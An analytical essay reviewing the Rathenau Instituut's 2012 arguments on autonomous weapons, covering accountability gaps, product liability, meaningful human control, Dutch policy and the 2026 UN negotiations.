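This reply has a consequence that the authors do not discuss. If robots killed half as many civilians as soldiers did, an army that kept using soldiers so that somebody could answer for each death would be accepting twice as many civilian deaths. Many of the people at risk would presumably prefer the robots. The authors could say that we should not trust such a figure, and they might add that a fault in one robot is a fault in every copy, so the average could change suddenly. But these objections are about whether robots are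 safer and no longer depend on accountability.

Royakkers and van Est had also moved closer to Sparrow, whose view of just war they had rejected in 2010. The 2012 book calls it a necessary condition of humanitarian law that somebody can always be held responsible for an undesired outcome. That overstates the law. States must prosecute war crimes, but a civilian can die in a lawful attack or an unpreventable accident without anyone being guilty.

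### Designers, makers and the South African gun

In October 2007 a computerised anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during a South African army exercise, killing nine soldiers and wounding fourteen. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, report that it fired 500 explosive rounds. The 2012 book uses the accident to ask who should answer when a robot does something nobody wanted: the designers, the manufacturer, the commanding officer, the defence ministry or the robot.

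Sparrow argues that we cannot fairly blame anybody if the failure was unforeseeable. He holds designers responsible only if they were negligent or did not tell the buyer enough about the risks. Van Est and his co-authors find this "not entirely convincing", because it sets the standard for designers too low by letting them warn the buyer instead of making the product safe.

They want designers to follow the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. It requires precautions when there are signs of a danger, even if science has not fully established it. This reverses the burden of proof for a new technology. Those who introduce a robot must show, or at least make plausible, that its risks are acceptable, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous.

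In practice, designers would use failure mode and effects analysis, which means listing what could go wrong and working out how the system would react to each failure, alone or in combination. They would then duplicate critical parts and make the robot switch itself off or go into standby when it detects a fault. For the South African gun, "it starts firing when it should not" belongs near the top of any such list, so the designers would have had to think about how to stop it. According to the book, they are morally responsible for the nine deaths if they did not do everything they reasonably could to make the gun safe, even if nobody could have predicted that particular fault.

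The authors then turn this moral duty into a legal one. Industrial robots already had to meet an international safety standard, ISO 10218. Military robots could have a similar standard and need a certificate before an army may use them. A manufacturer would show reasonable care by selling a robot only when convinced that it met the standard. The authors think this especially necessary because deadlines set by the US Congress, such as making a third of all ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, tempted manufacturers to hurry. Elsewhere in the book they suggest a "black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, to establish what went wrong. The political scientist Armin Krishnan proposes that if a defective robot killed people anyway, the army should withdraw all robots of that type at once.

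The authors conclude that there is no legal vacuum of the kind Sparrow describes if product liability law is used as a basis, although international law would have to define reasonable care more precisely. This is a good answer for the South African gun, whose victims were soldiers on an exercise in their own country, but a poor one for civilians in a war. Relatives of the passengers on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down sued the American government and the makers of the ship's air-defence system. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case on the ground that, in wartime encounters, nobody owes reasonable care to the people the military directs force against.

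Royakkers later became less confident. He and Peter Olsthoorn of the Netherlands Defence Academy write that product liability is inadequate as long as no regulations specify how reliable a military robot must be. They add that liability differs between countries, and that in military practice designers rarely have to answer for accidents caused by poor design.

### Self-learning robots and the responsibility gap

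The 2012 book accepts Sparrow's conclusion for self-learning robots, because designers can neither foresee nor control what these robots decide. Careful design does not help if the harmful decision came from something the robot learned. Control has passed to the robot, and it makes no sense to blame a robot. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. According to the book, nobody can bridge it without violating humanitarian law.

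The argument depends on people being unable to predict or control what a robot does, and by the book's own definitions this is true only of self-learning robots. If a robot with a fixed program attacks a school, investigators can find out whether the program contained an error, the makers tested the robot badly or an officer used it in the wrong place.

Yet when the authors call for a ban at the end of the chapter, they apply it to all autonomous armed robots, and their reason is that with a human in the loop somebody can always be held responsible. They had spent several pages arguing that somebody can be held responsible for a defective autonomous robot too. For robots with a fixed program, then, the case against autonomy rests mainly on distinction and proportionality. (In their view a human in the loop does not guarantee responsibility either, since they doubt that a morally disengaged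 operator can answer for a decision.)

The gap has since become more important than they expected, because nearly all modern image recognition is self-learning in the book's sense. It derives a model from examples and applies it to new cases. Engineers train a program on many pictures of tanks, for example, until it can recognise a tank that was not in those pictures. The drone in Zaporizhzhia probably used such software, which would put it in the category the book considered most dangerous.

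Royakkers and Olsthoorn define learning robots differently, as machines that change their own parameters during use and so develop new behaviour after leaving the factory. A drone whose software stays fixed after training is not a learning robot by this definition. But their example, borrowed from Matthias, is a system that learned to recognise lung cancer cells from microscope images, and such a system could also stay fixed after training.

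The choice of definition matters less if we ask what the designers can know. They may be unable to explain why the program mistook a bus for a tank, but they can test it on thousands of images and measure how often it makes that mistake. Someone who sends it to a town knowing that its error rate is one in fifty has accepted that risk. The gap in responsibility remains for failures that no reasonable test would have revealed, and for weapons that keep learning after the tests.

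### Responsibility through the chain of command

The 2012 book is mostly about designers and makers. Royakkers and Olsthoorn start with commanders, and we should not attribute their conclusion to van Est. Even if nobody approves the individual attacks, somebody has to plan the operation, set the limits within which the robot works and decide to send the robot. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders must take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent war crimes. Royakkers and Olsthoorn therefore think that a commander is at fault for using a robot in circumstances that make its use illegal, and that the manufacturer is responsible if the robot exceeds its specified limits.

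For robots whose behaviour no commander could have foreseen, Royakkers and Olsthoorn adopt a proposal by the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens. A sufficiently senior officer would accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robot does, in return for the prestige of the rank. Royakkers and Olsthoorn call this a "blank check". If no officer is willing to accept that responsibility, the army should not use the robot.

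The proposal would probably make armies more careful, because an officer who faces prison for a robot's mistakes will want to see the test results. But it conflicts with Royakkers and Olsthoorn's starting condition that people are responsible only for what they control and do knowingly. Signing a paper gives the officer no more control over the robot. If the officer did everything possible and the robot still killed a family, the army could punish the officer, but by that condition the officer would not be to blame.

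On designers' responsibility, they cite the political theorist Marcus Schulzke, who argues that even a learning robot can act only within the range its initial programming allows. The designers chose that range and can answer for it. They also cite Merel Noorman and Deborah Johnson, who study technology and responsibility and consider a robot badly designed if no human is responsible for it. On this view, assigning responsibility is part of the design and should be settled before anyone uses the weapon. But with programmers, manufacturers, ministries, commanders and operators all involved, each person's share of responsibility may become too small to identify.

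Royakkers and Olsthoorn admit that some gaps in responsibility will remain. They cite the philosopher Vincent Müller, who does not think this justifies a ban. In civilian life we expect people to take due care, and we accept that deaths sometimes occur for which nobody is to blame. Royakkers and Olsthoorn write that there may be many good reasons to renounce certain autonomous robots, but unclear responsibility is probably not one of them. This nearly reverses the 2012 book's argument for a ban. Royakkers still wanted limits on these weapons, but for a different reason. In *War without humans*, an interview in Technologist, he called automated killing "absurd" and said that humans should always make decisions about life and death.

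The attack in Zaporizhzhia fits this later view. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, officers sent a drone into a city and left the final choice of target to its software. They could have known that the drone might kill civilians without foreseeing the wall or the three victims. Bringing them before a court would be very difficult, but it would be just as difficult if a human pilot had picked the target.

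## Regulation: a ban, meaningful human control and limits on the spread of armed robots

Royakkers, Daemen and van Est close the military chapter of the Rathenau Instituut's 2012 book with three recommendations:

1. Countries should agree on an international ban on autonomous armed robots. They should do so soon, because the technology is developing fast and the human's part in the decision is already shrinking.
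2. Global arms control treaties should contain the spread of armed robots. The authors call this a necessary condition for responsibly developing such robots further and using them in military operations.
3. Governments, companies, scientists, lawyers and campaign groups should hold a broad international debate, with the aim of developing shared legal and ethical principles for the use of armed robots.

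The condition about treaties is stricter than the ban. It applies to all armed robots, including drones controlled by a crew in Nevada. The authors had earlier called the spread of armed robots almost unavoidable. If responsible development requires containing that spread, and nobody can contain it, then nobody should develop armed robots any further. The authors don't draw this conclusion and ask only that the Dutch government think the problems through before it uses such robots.

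### Which weapons the ban would cover

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey, Asaro, Sparrow and Altmann founded in 2009, had already asked for such a ban. At its 2010 workshop in Berlin, a large majority of participants signed a declaration that machines must not decide on the use of force and that at least one person must be personally responsible and legally accountable for every such decision.

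Van Est and his co-authors did not draft a treaty, and their definitions would work poorly in one. Under them, the ban would forbid the Goalkeeper guns on Dutch frigates and allow the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia, a result they surely did not want. They class the Goalkeeper as an autonomous robot, but the drone is not a robot by the book's definition because it cannot be reused.

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed better-fitting rules in 2021. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For all others, they would limit the types of target, the area and the duration of use, and keep the weapons away from civilians. Under these rules, the Goalkeeper could stay, the Korean border gun could not fire on its own, and no army could send a drone to look for petrol stations in a city. The organisation's president,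 Mirjana Spoljaric, was still calling for a legally binding instrument in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### The spread of armed robots

Royakkers, Daemen and van Est call proliferation the largest but most underestimated problem. Other weapons are hard to copy because governments keep the research secret and the parts are scarce. Research on robots is fairly open, much of the software is open source, and anyone can buy the parts at a reasonable price. Most of the technology also has civilian uses, so a buyer could turn a commercial robot into a weapon.

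A state can also copy a machine it captures. In late 2011 an American RQ-170, a stealth drone whose existence had been secret until 2009, came down almost intact in Iran, which announced that it would copy the technology. Some people suspected that Iran had brought it down with a cyberattack. Hacking was a danger in any case. Iraqis had intercepted video from a Predator in 2009, and in October 2011 a virus that records commands infected the Predator and Reaper systems. The virus did little harm, but the authors worried that another might make a drone uncontrollable, or that an enemy might take one over.

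They worried most about terrorists with armed robots. They cited Sharkey's prediction that a robot would soon replace a suicide bomber, and a scenario from Mary Cummings in which a small unmanned aircraft drops a biological weapon on a sports stadium.

Of their forecasts, this one came closest to being right. In 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters in Mosul dropped grenades from shop-bought drones. HCSS (2019), a think tank in The Hague, wrote that cheap electronic kits, open-source software and widely available drones were bringing such systems within reach of both states and armed groups.

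### What treaties can do about it

The authors admit that rules on the use of armed robots will not stop terrorists and insurgents, who ignore the laws of war. They still recommend treaties, which can bind the states where the sellers are. They also want United Nations rules on exports, action against illegal trade, and licences for dealers in military robot technology.

Such controls work best when there are few sellers and all of them take part. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement from 1987, are supposed to refuse almost all exports of drones that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, such as the Reaper. But China is not a member and sold armed drones to Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and in 2020 the United States loosened its interpretation of the rules. Controls are less likely to work for small drones, as the American minicomputer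 in the Zaporizhzhia drone shows.

By 2019 the Rathenau Instituut was looking for ways to intervene earlier. In its paper for parliament, it explains that companies need a licence to trade in any technology on the European Union's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. But member states find it hard to agree on additions to the list, and a technology that is already in use is hard to control. The institute therefore wanted the government to pay for research into the effects of such technologies. It also wanted universities to set up committees to examine the security risks of research, as several German universities had done. It wanted all institutions to follow the same policy, so that Eindhoven could not allow a project that Delft had refused.

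A committee of this kind could stop a project with an obvious military purpose, but it could hardly stop the work that matters most for autonomous weapons, because that work also has civilian uses. For example, a program that recognises vehicles from the air can also help manage traffic.

### The United States, China and arms control

The authors saw a large obstacle to arms control in the fact that major powers such as the United States and China are "no party to these treaties". As a general statement, this was wrong in 2012 and still is. Both countries belong to the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Both also belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states now negotiate about autonomous weapons, and have accepted its 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

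The claim is true of the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, and neither country has joined the International Criminal Court. Great powers seem to accept bans on weapons they can do without. This supports the authors' worry, since armies find autonomous weapons very useful.

In 2012 they thought a ban depended mainly on the United States, and they wanted the other NATO countries and the United Nations to bring the Americans to the negotiating table. The Americans took part when experts first met under the convention in May 2014, but getting them to agree to a ban has been much harder than getting them to attend. Since November 2012, Pentagon policy has allowed autonomous weapons as long as people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

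In 2018 China supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that develop new abilities by themselves. Hardly any army wants a weapon like that, so China would give up nothing under the ban.

### A human in the loop who cannot answer for the attack

The argument for a ban is that it would guarantee a responsible human. But in their 2010 article, Royakkers and van Est had argued that we cannot reasonably hold remote operators responsible, because they are morally detached and depend on what the machine shows them. If both arguments are right, even a ban that every country signed would leave armies with weapons whose operators cannot reasonably be held responsible for their actions.

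If a commander can be held responsible in place of a detached operator, a commander can presumably also be held responsible for an autonomous drone, and then the main reason given for the ban no longer holds.

Their own solution, a better interface, would help against the detachment that comes from abstract images, but much less when the machine has selected the information. An operator may see a sharp picture of a man, understand that he is about to die, and still not know why the system put him on the list or what evidence it left out.

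In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine about a program called Lavender, which they said had marked tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they spent about twenty seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using a program to identify terrorists and said its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a human approved each attack and the 2012 ban would not have applied.

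A ban could even encourage this practice, since the easiest way to comply would be to add an operator who presses a button. The shrinking human role cited as the reason to act quickly is a problem of remotely controlled weapons, which the proposed ban would not cover.

The two arguments fit together better if we read the 2010 article as a description of what an operator needs. To act freely and knowingly, operators would need to know where their information came from and how reliable it is, have enough time to check it, and be able to refuse without being punished. An army that could not provide this would have to find someone else who could be held responsible for the attack, or call it off. Royakkers and van Est do not make this proposal, but it would keep the purpose of their ban and extend it to remotely controlled drones.

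Human checks would also slow these systems down, and armies want them largely because they are fast. Where jamming cuts the link to the drone, the operator cannot check anything at the moment of attack, so people can only exercise control before the launch.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners use the term "meaningful human control" for the requirement that people understand a weapon well enough, and have enough influence over it, to be held responsible for its use. In 2019 the Dutch government wanted to make this the central principle. It opposed a moratorium on autonomous weapons and thought existing international law would be enough if there was meaningful human control.

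The Rathenau Instituut objected that nobody had made clear what meaningful human control involves, a point it had already made in its 2018 note for the parliamentary round table. The note describes a person who must decide whether to use an autonomous weapon, based on information from complex systems that combine, filter and interpret a large amount of data from many sources. The institute asked how much control that person has over the gathering of the information. It wanted an answer first, because politicians could not properly discuss which form of legal regulation to choose without one.

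This is the difficulty of the "clean" picture from the 2010 article, but the institute applies it to whoever decides to use the weapon, while Royakkers and van Est applied it to the drone operator. It is a good objection to the government's position, because the term "meaningful control" does not yet rule anything out if a minister cannot say whether twenty seconds per target counts.

The institute asks whether the Netherlands should support the rise of autonomous weapons or their dismantling, and leaves the answer to politicians and a public dialogue. It does not repeat the call for a ban, but no individual signed the paper, so this omission is weak evidence of van Est's own opinion.

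Defining human control before making rules can also delay regulation. States have argued about the definition for more than a decade, and a government that dislikes regulation can always ask for more clarification. Countries can adopt some rules sooner, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, without first settling how much a commander must know about a missile defence system.

### The Dutch government and its advisers

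In April 2015 the ministers of foreign affairs and defence asked the AIV, which advises on foreign policy, and the CAVV, which advises on international law, about autonomous weapons. Their answer, *Autonome wapensystemen* (2015), is based on a broader idea of the loop than the Rathenau Instituut's book uses.

The AIV and CAVV give the example of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that flies over an area and attacks the radar installations it finds there. Nobody approves the individual target or can stop the attack, so in the narrow sense the human is out of the loop. But before launch, people choose the type of target, the area and the length of the search, and weigh the possible consequences for civilians. The AIV and CAVV call this planning the "wider loop" and think that humans play a crucial part in it. In their view the weapon does not really choose anything, since it carries out rules that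 people programmed. They expected liability to shift to those who take the earlier decisions, without leaving a gap in liability. They advised against a moratorium.

The wider loop explains how a commander can be responsible for a Harpy, which looks for something as distinctive as a military radar signal. But it is too easy a test of control, because landmines pass it too. Somebody decides where to lay a mine and what weight will set it off, yet most countries have banned anti-personnel mines because those decisions don't determine who will step on them years later. Control depends on how well the people who plan the attack can foresee what the weapon will encounter. The AIV and CAVV do mention limits on time and area, which have to provide most of the protection.

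The government built on the same idea in April 2018, when the ministers of foreign affairs and defence, Blok and Bijleveld-Schouten (2018), told parliament that people must always remain responsible and liable for the use of weapons, even weapons with autonomous functions. Van Est and his co-authors, however, were asking whether anybody would have enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame. The ministers' principle is hard to object to, but declaring that somebody is liable does not answer that question.

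In a new report in 2021, the two bodies found that the development and use of autonomous weapons had grown strongly since 2015, while geopolitical changes had made international agreement less likely. They also noted growing concern about the lack of clear regulation.

In 2022 the Netherlands and six other European countries proposed to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. The ban the Dutch government now supports is much narrower than the one van Est and his co-authors wanted, because a drone that picks its own target after an officer has sent it out is still within a chain of command. The proposal's effect therefore depends almost entirely on the rules for the weapons that remain legal.

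### Whether states would keep to a ban

In a 2021 radio discussion with Daan Kayser of the peace organisation PAX, HCSS founder Rob de Wijk predicted that countries would certainly use autonomous weapons and that this would lead to an arms race, mainly because such weapons can spare a country's own soldiers. HCSS's *Hoe realistisch is een verbod op killerrobots* summarises the discussion.

He is probably right about the incentive, but an arms race is also a reason to want a treaty, since each side may prefer neither having the weapons to both having them. Such a treaty would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count, because they can't see from the outside whether a drone waits for an operator's approval. An army could also remove that step with a software update.

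The landmine treaty shows both the value and the limits of a ban. It made anti-personnel mines disreputable, and even the United States, which never joined, hardly used them for decades. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because they wanted mines on their own borders. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from the start.

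### The United Nations talks in 2026

The Netherlands has recently had unusual influence on the negotiations because it has been overseeing them. On 5 September 2026 its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text is not binding, but the Dutch government called it a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). The text gave the parties a common starting point, which they lacked in 2015, when they could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was.

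In November the parties had to decide what to do with it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating rules that would prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

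The convention takes decisions by consensus, so any one country can block them. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the parties agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia, which, like the United States, wants fewer restrictions on developing such weapons.

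Van Est and his co-authors were right to expect American resistance, but they did not foresee how much Russia would matter. They also wanted a ban before the weapons became common, and the chance for that has largely passed. The countries that want binding rules could still negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions, though it would not bind the armies furthest ahead.

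Meanwhile the Dutch army is changing faster than the law. The defence ministry wants unmanned systems to deliver more than half of its operational effects within five years, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Defensie zet onbemande systemen centraal*, which describes the ministry's white paper of June 2026. In September parliament's defence committee asked the cabinet how it deals with the risks of these systems, including safety and legal responsibility. 1848.nl's *Risico's en regulering van onbemenste systemen en AI* (2026) contains the cabinet's letter in reply. The ministry will have to order many of the systems before the talks in Geneva are due to end. In 2012 Marcial Hernandez had recommended buying such systems first and discussing the ethics of their use afterwards.
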